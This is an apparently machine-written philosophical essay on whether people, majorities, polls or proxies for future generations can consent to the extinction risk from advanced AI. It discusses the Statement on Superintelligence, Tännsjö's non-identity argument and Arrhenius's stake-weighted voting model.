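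Unanimous agreement might not be enough to justify risking extinction, even if someone could get it. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) considers a case in which everyone freely decides not to have children. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved, so this extinction would not be bad. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On a view like Sidgwick's, taking a risk of extinction could be wrong even if all eight billion people agreed to it.

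### Whether people would have agreed

Since nobody can get everyone's actual agreement, one substitute is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient. Applied to AI, it would let a majority tell people in the minority that they would have agreed if they had thought clearly.

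But reasonable people follow different rules for choosing under risk. Hansson draws this lesson from the debate over John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst outcome, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximize the average. Someone as cautious as Rawls's choosers might refuse almost any avoidable risk of extinction, while someone who maximizes expected years of life could accept the 97% risk in Bostrom's simplest model. We therefore can't use hypothetical consent to decide which of these rules to follow on everyone's behalf.

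It also matters that the patient is unconscious. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch argues that hypothetical consent sometimes makes a moral difference, and he separates two concerns about autonomy. Sovereignty is roughly having the final word about one's own life, and nonalienation is roughly not having one's life go against one's deepest commitments. A guess about what people would want might help with nonalienation, but it can't give them the final word. Unlike the patient, most people can answer for themselves, and if they refuse, a guess that they would consent doesn't override their refusal.

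### Whether the exchange of risks is fair

Hansson's own substitute is fairness. He starts from the rule that nobody should face a risk unless it brings them a greater benefit. This rule would forbid most traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive. But it can permit driving as a system, in which people put up with each other's cars and get to drive their own. People can also exchange different risks, as when one person lives near a factory whose products somebody else uses, and benefits from a factory near somebody else's home. Such a system could still help everyone a little while leaving one class with nearly all the dangerous jobs. Hansson therefore concludes that a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

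Under this rule, a majority can't accept a risk for a minority just by outnumbering it. The arrangement has to be good for each person, and AI development does not obviously meet that condition. People who let others drive can drive too, but not everyone could take a turn at imposing a 2% risk of extinction, because humanity would not survive that many turns. A 20-year-old might well be better off waiting ten years for safer AI, even if a sick 80-year-old would not. Extinction would also kill everyone, while success would make some people, such as shareholders, much richer than others.

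The companies could improve the exchange by sharing the gains. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, people often treat compensation as part of what justifies a risky but useful activity. Victims or their families can normally collect it after the harm, but an extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Any compensation would therefore have to be provided beforehand, perhaps as a share in the companies or guaranteed access to new medicines. That might satisfy some people who now object, but not those who would refuse the risk at any price.

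Someone also has to apply Hansson's rule. Whether a system works to a person's advantage depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how large the benefits would be, and people disagree about both. If the companies judge for themselves whether the exchange is fair, the people at risk have no say and must rely on the companies to consider their interests.

### Whether a majority can decide for the rest

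Majorities accept risks of death on behalf of minorities, for example when they raise a speed limit. This seems legitimate partly because the extra risk to each person is small. The outvoted minority can also campaign to lower the limit again, and they have rights that the majority can't vote away.

A 10% risk of extinction is enormous, nobody could reverse extinction, and people who were outvoted would have nowhere to move to. Their most basic right, the right not to be killed, would be at stake. A majority vote would still be better than a decision by a company's board, because it treats people as equals and makes the decision-makers accountable to people outside the company. But the people who were outvoted still wouldn't have consented to the risk.

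Requiring a larger majority reduces the number of people who face the risk against their will, but even if 90% of humanity had to approve, up to 800 million people could still be in that position. A supermajority rule also favors whichever option needs no vote. If building the AI needs two-thirds approval, slightly more than a third of humanity can keep a possible cure from everyone else, and if stopping needs two-thirds, the same share can keep everyone at risk. Weighting votes by what people have at stake would change who wins, but it would not help anyone who was still outvoted.

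A majority can probably accept an extinction risk for everyone only if the risk is small enough to be comparable to those people routinely live with. If the risk is larger, a majority could still reasonably refuse it for everyone, because people who want the benefits can try again later. But if a majority voted to accept it, the people who were outvoted would have a serious complaint.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

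The *Statement on Superintelligence* is the most prominent attempt to make public support a condition for building dangerous AI. The Future of Life Institute, an AI research and advocacy group, released it in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". By mid-2026, more than 71,000 people had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security advisor Susan Rice.

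Requiring both scientific agreement and public support partly answers the worry about majorities. If scientists must first agree that superintelligence will be safe, the public can't vote to accept a 10% risk just because most people want the benefits. Prohibition is also the default, so it stays in place if people express no view.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". His description fits the scientific condition but leaves out the one about public support. The prohibition would remain if most people did not want superintelligence, even if everybody agreed it was safe.

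The wording does not define buy-in or specify how strong it has to be, which public has to give it or who decides whether it exists. The institute has also used other phrases. In its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) complains that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent". Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats "strong public buy-in" and adds that decisions about how AI transforms society require "democratic support". It also changes the scientific condition from a consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely to a consensus that it *can* be, which is weaker because a careless company might fail to do what a careful one could.

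"Buy-in" is the weakest of these terms. Managers often use it to mean getting people to go along with a plan the managers have already chosen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI and signed the Statement, remembers hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (AI that can do most of what people can), or people would not let it be built. A successful advertising campaign might produce strong buy-in without anyone learning what the risk was.

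*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, includes much of the criticism the Statement drew for its vagueness when it came out. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign, because enforcing it might take a global body with unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor is far easier to regulate. One reader asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. Probably few have, but inventors have rarely thought their technology might kill everyone.

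Tegmark's reply works for a call to action, but eventually somebody would have to decide whether the condition had been met. Häggström offers a partial standard of elections that center on AI risk, with an electorate that understands it. National elections would still leave out people in other countries, and voters choose candidates for many reasons. A referendum in every country on one specific plan would come closer, if voters saw the best available estimates of the risk and could choose to wait. They would also need to be able to change their minds for as long as the plan could still be stopped, as patients can before an operation. A deliberating assembly could help write the referendum question, but its members could not consent for everyone else.

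### Why a poll is not consent

The institute released a poll of 2,000 adults in the United States alongside the Statement. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that while developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or should never be developed, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a later survey of 1,004 likely voters, found that 69% agreed with a prohibition until there was both scientific consensus and strong public support, and 9% disagreed.

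People's answers depend heavily on the alternatives they are offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely US voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. These answers are consistent, since someone can prefer a ban to no regulation and standards to a ban. But a company that wanted permission to build, or a campaigner who wanted a ban, could get a majority by choosing which alternative to compare the ban with.

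A poll with better questions would still not amount to consent. A patient who consents to an operation knowingly permits a surgeon to do something that would otherwise be wrong. People answering an online survey give an opinion, usually after reading a few lines, and have no reason to think that a company will treat it as permission. Pollsters can estimate what people outside the sample think, but those people haven't agreed to anything, and consent has to come from the person whose life is at risk.

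Polls are much better at showing that consent is missing than that it has been given. A single refusal rules out unanimity, and when 64% of a national sample want superhuman AI delayed or never developed, developers can hardly claim that country's buy-in. The institute's polls therefore support its complaint about the companies, but a future poll with the opposite result would not amount to permission to go ahead.

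## Establishing whether people not yet born are affected

Pollsters can contact a sample of living people, but people not yet born cannot answer a survey, let alone consent to a risk. If a decision about AI affects them, every consultation on it leaves out people who should have a say under the all-affected principle. Some philosophers argue, however, that our decisions hardly affect future people at all.

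### Tännsjö's argument

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), wrote down an argument that other theorists had mostly taken for granted:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it.
2. Our ordinary political decisions affect future people.
3. We have no way of including future people in our decisions.
4. Therefore the all-affected principle is wrong, or at least utopian.

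If the principle is an ideal, as Arrhenius argues, we could follow it in part even if it is "utopian", by including all the affected people we can. Tännsjö rejects this compromise because the people left out may have the most at stake, and the decision would then be biased toward everyone else. He suggests that if we can't include everybody, it might be better to include nobody. For AI, that would create the kind of bias he wants to avoid, because somebody always makes the decision, and excluding the rest of the living would bias it toward a few companies.

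Some theorists deny the third premise and want to reserve seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö objects that future people could never hold such representatives responsible, and denies the second premise instead.

### Who would have been born anyway

Tännsjö sorts future people into three kinds relative to a particular decision. Necessary people will exist whichever option is chosen. Actual people will exist because of the option that is chosen, and merely possible people would have existed if another option had been chosen. Actual and merely possible people are both contingent, since they exist under one option but not another.

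A decision can make necessary people better or worse off, but Tännsjö thinks that a couple of generations after a major political decision, hardly anyone alive is a necessary person. The reason comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split-second delay would probably have led to a different sperm fertilizing the egg.

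Parfit imagines a choice between two economic policies, one of which would make living standards slightly higher over the next century. The details of people's lives would differ under the two policies, so over time more and more people would marry someone different, and even couples who married under both would conceive their children at different times. After three centuries, Parfit thought, nobody in the community would have been born under both policies.

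Much smaller policies also change who is born. The European Commission found that Erasmus, a European program that sends university students abroad, may have led to more than a million births since 1987. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, which reports this finding, adds that most of these people would very likely not exist without the program.

In another of Parfit's examples, a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that, though the later lives are still worth living. The people in the poorer period cannot complain that conservation would have been better for them, because they would never have been born if the community had chosen it. This is the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying that a choice harms people who would not have existed without it.

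Tännsjö concludes that our political decisions do not affect remote future people, so the second premise is false and the all-affected principle need not be given up. This conclusion doesn't depend on distance in time, since Tännsjö accepts that someone who hides a can of poisoned food harms whoever eats it many generations later. Hiding a can changes hardly anything in the meantime, so the victim could well have existed anyway. A decision about advanced AI would change a great deal, and that could include who is born.

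### The two kinds of catastrophe

If AI caused human extinction, the people who would otherwise have been born would remain merely possible, and Tännsjö finds it hard to see how failing to create someone could affect them. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people alive but would not affect the generations that might have followed.

If humanity survives but permanently loses control, future people will exist and may have much to complain about. Someone born under AI rule in 2150 could say that the developers should have waited. Tännsjö would reply that if they had, somebody else would have been born instead. A technology that changes how people work and where they live also changes who has children together, so nearly everyone alive in 2150 would owe their existence to the decision to build it.

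Tännsjö applies this reasoning even to people whose lives are so miserable that they ask, "why did you do this to us?" He holds that the decision did not affect them, because without it they would never have existed, and he does not count that as being better off. This is very hard to believe. If a decision in 2026 led to an AI regime that kept people in constant agony, and also led to those people being born, most of us would say that the decision had affected them.

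Tännsjö claims to use the ordinary notion of affecting someone, but the argument seems to depend on a narrower one, on which a decision affects people only if they would have been better or worse off without it. That test gives strange results even for people who are already alive. Suppose two assassins aim at the same person, and one fires a second before the other would have. The first assassin kills the victim but shortens their life by only a second. Similarly, a company that built a lethal model could argue that its decision shortened everyone's life by only a week, because a rival would have released one a week later.

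Partly because of cases like the assassins, the philosopher Thomas Bontly proposes that a choice is worse for someone if it has a bad effect on them, whatever would have happened otherwise. The decision to build would then be worse for the people of 2150 if it caused their lack of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Wasserman's reply to such proposals, that a hardship may be acceptable if one could not have had one's life without it. That may show that these people were not harmed on balance, but under the all-affected principle it matters only whether the decision affected them.

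### Children and babies born before the catastrophe

Many of the people we call future generations are already alive. About 2.4 billion people, or 29.3% of humanity, are under 18, according to figures from Egypt's statistics agency in SceneNow's *Egypt’s Child Population Reaches 39.7 Million in Early 2025*. They exist whatever anyone now decides about AI, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise for them. Extinction would kill them. If humanity instead lost control of its future, a child who is ten in 2026 could still be living under AI rule in 2100, at age 84.

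Almost no one under 18 can vote. Michigan Public (2025) cites UNICEF's finding that about 90% of countries and territories set the voting age at 18 or higher. Austria, Brazil and a few others let people vote at 16 or 17, and the UK plans to join them. The UK government's *Votes at 16* (2026) reasons much like the all-affected principle, on the grounds that today's decisions will affect young people for the rest of their lives. That is at least as true of a 12-year-old. The usual reason for excluding children that young is doubt about their judgment, not doubt that decisions affect them.

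Babies born in the next few years are a slightly harder case. UN estimates collected by liuyanguu (2024) put the number of children under five at 647 million, which implies roughly 130 million births a year. At that rate, about 1.3 billion more people will be born in the decade that Hubinger's warning covered. Some of them are already in the womb and are necessary people, but others will be born only because of decisions that AI companies make this year.

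Suppose two people meet in 2027 because both take jobs at a new data center, and they have a daughter in 2028. In 2032 somebody switches on a model that kills everyone. The daughter's existence is contingent on the decision to build the data center, so its builders could say that she would have had no life without them. The person who switches on the model can't say that, because by then she is four years old and would otherwise have gone on living. AI companies take many such steps, and each can harm everyone alive at the time. People running a consultation in 2027 could be almost certain that children like her would be born, even though they couldn't name them.

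The puzzle matters much less for an early catastrophe than for a late one. If AI kills everyone in the 2030s, nearly all the dead will be people alive today or born within a few years. The puzzle still applies to people who would live under AI rule in the twenty-second century, and to those who would never be born because humanity had died out.

### Harm without a comparison

The threshold conception of harm can give the people of 2150 a complaint without comparing their lives with what would have happened otherwise. On this conception, an action harms people if it leaves them below some minimum level of well-being, and so worse off than they ought to be, even if the same action brought them into existence. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires that they would not have been in this condition without the action, which is true of people who would otherwise never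 have been born. If the agent cannot avoid doing harm of this kind, it counts only when the agent fails to minimize it.

A case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka shows why this is attractive. A couple signs a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave, in return for $50,000. The child's life is hard but worth living, and without the contract this child would almost certainly never have been born. The couple's act is still outrageous, and the natural explanation is that they wronged the child. Developers who took a large reward now and left later generations under permanent AI rule would be doing something similar.

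The threshold conception misses some harms. If a thief steals a millionaire's car, the victim is clearly harmed but stays far above any plausible minimum. The usual solution is to say that an action harms people if it either makes them worse off than they would have been or leaves them below the minimum. The first test covers people alive today, and the second covers people whose existence depends on the decision.

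The minimum is harder to define. Suppose AI systems kept everyone healthy, housed and entertained but never let people change how the world is run. These people would have a complaint only if the minimum includes self-determination, as Warren's version of the all-affected principle suggests. But then most people in history also fell below the minimum, because they lived under rulers they could not remove, and their parents seem to have harmed them by having them.

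A variation on Kavka's case raises the same worry. If an enslaved couple with no hope of escape have a child, the child will be born a slave, but it seems wrong to condemn the couple. One answer is that the couple in the original case exploited their child and the enslaved couple did not. Developers who could have waited for safer AI but went ahead for the profits look more like the original couple, while people who later had children under AI rule would look more like the enslaved couple.

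Parfit also objected that people who are glad to be alive would presumably waive any right that the decision violated. But someone can be glad to exist and still have a complaint, as the slave child may be glad to be alive and still object to the contract. Also, if we only guess that the child would waive the right, the consent is hypothetical.

Another approach avoids the question of exactly who will be born. Critics argued to Tännsjö that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will all want us not to leave nuclear waste that poisons them. Tännsjö replied that each of them whose life was worth living should be glad we disposed of the waste as we did, and that a group can't have an interest that none of its members has. In the Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy mentions the possibility of assigning rights to future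 persons as a type, whichever particular people come to exist. Political decisions often affect people who can't yet be identified. A city council, for example, can harm next year's residents by neglecting the sewers. But most of those residents already exist, so the example does not fully answer Tännsjö.

*Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* avoids the comparison by arguing that democracy involves taking turns at governing and being governed, and that people who accept this have agreed in principle to let others govern after them, including future generations. If so, permanently handing control to AI would be wrong because it would end the turns, whether or not anyone's life went badly. This seems to identify what is wrong in the case where people are comfortable but powerless. But the argument doesn't entitle people to govern before their turn, so although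 it limits what the living may decide, it gives the unborn no say in the decision.

Threshold harm and turn-taking both give good reason to treat people born under AI rule as affected. Neither applies to people who never exist, because there is then nobody who could fall below a minimum or lose a turn.

### Whether existence is a benefit

One way to count possible people as affected is to hold, as some philosophers do, that we benefit people by creating them if their lives are worth living. Extinction would then deprive countless possible people of an enormous benefit, and they would have more at stake than the living. Tännsjö calls this way of speaking "fanciful", though as a utilitarian he has no objection in principle to weighing the well-being these people would have had.

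This reply has odd results in both kinds of catastrophe. If humanity survives under AI rule, the developers have benefited the people of 2150, which weakens those people's complaint. The harm falls mainly on people who never exist, because they have lost a larger benefit, life in a freer 2150. The reasoning that applies to extinction also implies that a couple who decide against a third child have deprived someone of a whole life, though few people believe that the couple is accountable to that child.

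The philosopher David Heyd rejects the comparison between existing and never existing, arguing that a person who never exists has no level of well-being, not even zero. Whether or not he is right, one can think that nobody has a right to be created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the view that future people will have rights once they exist, but that merely possible people have no right to come into existence. This seems the most reasonable position. It means that the all-affected principle can't count people who are never born because of extinction among those owed a say.

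### What the living lose if nobody comes after them

The loss of future generations can still affect living people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be horrified and that much of what they do would start to seem pointless. For example, a scientist working on a cancer treatment that might take decades to develop would have little reason to continue.

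Some of that horror would come from the thought of friends and children dying young. To remove this factor, Scheffler considers the universal infertility in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody's life is cut short, yet Scheffler thinks people would lose interest in many of the things they value. Much of what we do therefore seems to depend on expecting other people to live after us, including people we will never meet.

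This conjecture about how people would react may be wrong. Visiting a friend or listening to music, for example, doesn't obviously depend on there being future generations. But the conjecture only has to be true of some activities for most people to have a stake in humanity's survival beyond their own lifetimes.

Calculations of what people have to lose from AI often omit their concern for future generations. Häggström has this concern and complains that Bostrom's model leaves it out. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have such preferences. Including them would generally make extinction count as worse for people now alive, and would matter especially for the old. Someone with nine years left has far fewer years to lose than a 20-year-old, but may care just as much whether humanity continues. This brings their stakes closer together, which slightly strengthens the case for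 equal votes.

The people in Scheffler's thought experiment know what is coming, but an AI catastrophe might happen so suddenly that nobody has time to despair. Even so, people can have interests in what happens after their deaths, which is why it seems wrong to ignore a dead person's will. A composer who hopes that people will play her music in 200 years loses something if nobody is left to play it, even if she dies without knowing.

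However, these interests belong to the living, and protect future people only as long as the living care about them. Some people don't, such as the AI successionists Häggström mentions, who favor AI systems replacing humanity. If everyone alive came to share that view, Scheffler's argument would give nobody a reason to object to extinction.

### Wrongs without a victim

Tännsjö concludes that an action can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular. Parfit gives an example that makes this plausible. A government can afford only one of two medical programs. One tests pregnant women and treats the fetus for a rare condition. The other tests women before they conceive and tells those with the condition to wait at least two months, until it has gone. Each program would prevent the same number of children from being born with the same disability.

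Parfit imagined a government choosing between two programs to prevent a disability in children. The pregnancy program would help particular children, while the other program would cause different children to be born, without the disability. Parfit thought this difference should not affect the government's choice. If he was right, we have reason to make future lives go better even when doing so makes no individual better off.

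This view gives a strong reason to avoid both kinds of AI catastrophe. A future in which people govern themselves is better than one in which they can't, even if different people live in it, and many philosophers think that a long and happy future is better than none. Simple versions of the view, on which we should just maximize total well-being, imply that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. But we don't need to solve that problem to think that ending humanity would be a great loss.

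Counting future generations can also change the answer a great deal. Bostrom's 97% figure leaves them out. In an earlier paper, he included them and found that even very long delays in technological development could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

But a duty owed to nobody does not give anyone a claim to take part in a decision. We might have a duty not to burn the only copy of a great poem, but that duty would not entitle anyone to vote on the poem's behalf. Similarly, the loss of the future may be the strongest reason not to risk extinction without being a reason to give the people who would have lived in it representatives in an assembly. Tännsjö accepts this and suggests that on such questions a democracy should aim for the morally right answer instead of adding up interests.

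### Owed consideration but not a say

Even if AI will affect future people, they may have no claim to a say. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Eerik Lagerspetz (2015) reads the principle as giving people a right to help make decisions that affect them, so it can apply only to people who can take part in politics. People born in 2150 cannot take part in a decision made in 2026. Appointing someone to look after their interests might improve the decision, but they cannot authorize that person, so Lagerspetz does not count this as participation or as something they have a right to.

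Gillerke reaches a similar conclusion in *Establishing Intergenerational Boundaries*, arguing that neither the all-affected principle nor the all-subjected principle can justify giving future people votes or vetoes. In Gillerke's view, the two principles support only weaker measures, such as taking future people's interests into account and hearing the arguments on their side.

This view has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the non-identity problem, but it has difficulty accounting for young children, who can't take part in politics either. Lagerspetz limits the principle to competent adults to set aside disputes about children, yet the 647 million children under five make up about 8% of everyone an extinction would kill. If the principle does nothing for them, it leaves out people whom the decision affects as severely as anyone.

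Having parents to speak for them is a weak reason to treat babies differently from people not yet born. Babies don't authorize their parents, so if we accept parents as proxies, authorization can't be essential. A better reason is that babies will grow up among the people who spoke for them and can tell them what they got wrong. People born in 2150 will be able to judge us only after we have died.

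The disagreement also depends on what counts as a say. Fung and Gray's passive kind of influence, through a mandatory review of a decision's effects, needs no action from the people affected, so future people can have it as easily as babies can. Lagerspetz might call this consideration rather than a say, but a company that had to publish what its plans would mean for people born under AI rule, and answer objections, would be under more pressure than one that only promised to think about them. Any view that counts the people of 2150 as affected seems to imply that they are owed at least this kind of review. It is much less clear whether anyone should also vote on their behalf.

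## Weighing votes cast for future people

A published review of how AI might affect people in 2150 would give them some influence, but it would leave open how much their interests should count against those of the living, which votes would settle. Suppose every possible future person had a perfect proxy, who knew how each option would affect that person and voted for whichever was better for them. Nobody could appoint such proxies, but imagining them shows what would result from votes for future people even if no proxy were biased or mistaken.

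An example from Tännsjö shows why merely possible people would need proxies too. One policy leads to ten billion very happy future people, and another leads to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If only the people who end up existing have proxies, the proxies will approve of whichever policy we choose, because the people they speak for are glad to be alive. If every possible person has one vote, the eleven billion outvote the ten billion, which Tännsjö thinks is even worse. If votes are weighted by stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, the very happy people win, because each has far more to gain from existing.

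### What perfect proxies would choose

In a paper in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (Roussos and Bowman, 2021), Arrhenius works out what such a system would choose in general. He calls the proxies guardian angels and makes six assumptions:

1. Every living person who is able to vote has a vote weighted by their stake.
2. Every future person, and every living person who can't vote adequately, has a guardian angel whose vote has the weight of that person's stake.
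3. A person's stake in the choice between A and B is |I(A) − I(B)|, where I(A) and I(B) measure how well each option satisfies that person's interests. The scale is the same for everyone and has a meaningful zero.
4. If a person exists under only one option, their stake is the value of their interests under that option.
5. People who vote for themselves choose whichever option is better for them.
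6. The rule compares options two at a time, and the one with more weighted votes wins.

The fourth assumption makes sense only if existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. If it can, a life at level zero is neither better nor worse than no life. A guardian angel then votes for the option in which their charge exists if the charge's life would be above zero, and against it if below.

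The result follows by addition. Someone who exists under both options adds I(A) − I(B) to A's lead over B. Someone who exists only under A adds I(A), and someone who exists only under B subtracts I(B). A's lead is therefore the total well-being under A minus the total under B. This means the vote ranks options exactly as they are ranked by total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being overall. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed this for a fixed population, and Arrhenius extends it to choices that affect who is born. The result still holds if some people vote for the greatest total instead of their own interests, since anyone who switches sides to do so joins the side that was already winning.

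Total utilitarianism implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Weighting votes by stakes has the same implication, which could matter for AI. Suppose that a self-governing humanity would have 100 billion descendants with 50 units of well-being each, while a world run by AI systems would contain six trillion people with one unit each. Those voting on behalf of the six trillion would win by six trillion weighted votes to five trillion.

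Arrhenius points out that the same kind of result follows if votes depend on something other than well-being, such as how much control people have over their lives, as long as it can be measured and compared in the same way. If people under AI rule had even a little control, a large enough number of them would still outvote people who were free. He leaves open whether this refutes the voting scheme or gives us a new, democratic reason to accept the repugnant conclusion. Doubting the scheme seems more reasonable, because its assumptions are much easier to doubt than the badness of the outcome. Tännsjö, however, accepts the repugnant conclusion and has defended it for years.

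### If existing cannot be a benefit

Arrhenius also considers the view that existing can't be better or worse for anyone than not existing. Contingent people then have nothing at stake, and their guardian angels abstain or vote at random. The decision falls to people who will exist under both options, and the ranking depends only on their total well-being. Since most future people are contingent, Arrhenius expects that in practice the living would nearly always decide.

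Bostrom's 97% limit on the risk that living people should accept is in effect the result of such a vote. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom stresses that other factors also matter and that the analysis including future generations "might never get done". Häggström complains that this lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies the numbers seem to support, and argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

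The view that existing can't be a benefit also denies a vote to the people with the strongest complaints, since even the guardian angels of people in constant agony would have to abstain. Many people hold instead that we have a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. This would let the guardian angels of miserable people vote. But if even a few of the people born after us were going to be miserable, the only votes cast for contingent people would be for extinction. Philosophers have also found the asymmetry hard to justify, and Krister Bykvist and Tim Campbell, in the same volume as Arrhenius, argue that one recent attempt fails.

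### A vote on building AI now

Arrhenius considers only options whose outcomes are certain, so this extension to risk is not his, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that building advanced AI now would benefit the eight billion people alive by an average of 3 units each, after subtracting their own risk of dying, but would carry a 10% chance of extinction. Waiting would carry no such risk. If humanity survives, 100 billion more people will live, with 50 units each.

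The living cast 24 billion votes for building. If existing can be a benefit, each future person can expect 50 units if we wait but only 45 if we build, because building carries a 10% chance that they will never live. Each therefore has 5 units at stake, and their guardian angels together cast 500 billion votes against building. If existing can't be a benefit, future people lose nothing from extinction, and building wins by 24 billion votes to none.

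This calculation assumes that the same people would be born either way, which the non-identity problem makes very unlikely. Suppose instead that building might lead to one group of 100 billion people, and waiting would lead to an entirely different group. The guardian angels of the first group cast 4.5 trillion votes for building, which is 90% of 5 trillion. The guardian angels of the second group cast 5 trillion votes against, so the margin against building among future people is still 500 billion.

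| Can existing be a benefit? | Who is born | Votes for building | Votes for waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Same people either way | 24 billion | 500 billion | Waiting wins by 476 billion |
| Yes | Different people | 4,524 billion | 5,000 billion | Waiting wins by 476 billion |
| No | Either | 24 billion | 0 | Building wins by 24 billion |

So the non-identity problem doesn't change which side wins a simple majority, but it could change the result under other rules. Waiting gets 95% of the votes if the same people are born and only about 52% if different people are. A rule that required two-thirds to stop a project would block building in the first case and allow it in the second, although the total gains and losses are identical.

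The result is not very sensitive to the size of the risk. If the living still gained 3 units each, future people would outvote them whenever the chance of extinction was above 0.48%. With a 10% risk, the living would win only if there were fewer than 4.8 billion future people.

Votes cast for future people would sometimes favor taking the risk. If building now raised each later life from 50 units to 60, future people could expect 54 units from building and 50 from waiting, so their representatives would vote to build despite the 10% risk. This would be a weak argument for haste if waiting only delayed building by ten years, since nearly all of the 100 billion future people would enjoy the benefits anyway.

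### Whether the unborn should be able to outvote us

Arrhenius acknowledges that future people would sometimes crowd out the influence of the living, and notes that the philosopher Lars Bergström sees a fundamental conflict between democracy and representing the future. But losing a vote is not in itself undemocratic. In the example, each future person has 5 units at stake and each living person has 3, so the future side would win even if it had only eight billion members. Someone who accepted the proportional version of the all-affected principle could hardly object if eight billion foreigners with that much to lose won a vote.

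A better objection is that the living would be a permanent minority. The guardian angels would decide almost any question with lasting effects, from energy policy to public debt. In 2150, the guardian angels of later generations would outvote the people then alive, and no generation would govern itself until close to the end of human history. Ordinary minorities can also hope to persuade the majority or bargain with it, but a guardian angel's vote depends only on a calculation of a future person's interests.

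In practice, some living person would have to do the calculation. As with stake-weighted votes for the living, whoever made the estimates would gain power, but here they would control hundreds of billions of votes, against 24 billion for everyone alive. An AI company that wanted to go ahead could leave the estimates to an economist who expected wonderful results. This is an objection to putting something like Arrhenius's theorem into practice, but not to the theorem itself, which assumes that the guardian angels are perfect.

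It also matters what the unborn would impose on the living. In the example, their votes deprive living people of a benefit, perhaps only for a while. Suppose instead that building would be bad for the living, at −3 units each, but would lead to a trillion future people rather than 100 billion if it went well. The guardian angels would vote overwhelmingly to build, and eight billion people would face a 10% risk of death for the sake of people who might otherwise never exist. It is already hard for a majority of the living to justify a large risk of death to those who vote against it. It would be even harder for a majority made up of possible people, because if the living refused, the people who missed out would never exist and so could not complain.

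### Capping or discounting their votes

A natural compromise is to give future people some votes, but fewer than their stakes imply. The philosopher Danielle Zwarthoed writes in *Political Representation of Future Generations* (2018) that anyone who does this needs a further argument for giving them less influence.

One method is to discount later lives by a fixed percentage a year. Suppose that the 100 billion people are born evenly over 800 years, or 125 million a year, which is close to the present birth rate. At a discount rate of 3%, the 500 billion votes against building shrink to about 21 billion, and the living narrowly win. At 2%, they shrink to about 31 billion and the living lose, so a difference of one percentage point would change the decision on whether to risk extinction.

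Either rate is hard to justify. Bostrom uses 3% in some models to represent people's impatience about their own lives, but someone who wants their own pleasures sooner isn't entitled to count another person's life for less because it comes later. In *Representing Future Generations* (Thompson, 2010), the political theorist Dennis Thompson considers better reasons, including that future people will probably be richer than we are and that we don't know what they will want. Thompson replies that wealth may not make up for irreversible damage, and that some wants are easy to predict, such as not wanting to live with toxic chemicals. Thompson also argues that the less we know about what future people will want, the more reason we have to protect their ability to decide for themselves. They would lose that ability if AI permanently disempowered humanity.

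Future people might never exist, which is a good reason to give their votes less weight, but this uncertainty should be counted in the probabilities and has a smaller effect. If humanity faced a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes, the 500 billion votes would fall to about 344 billion.

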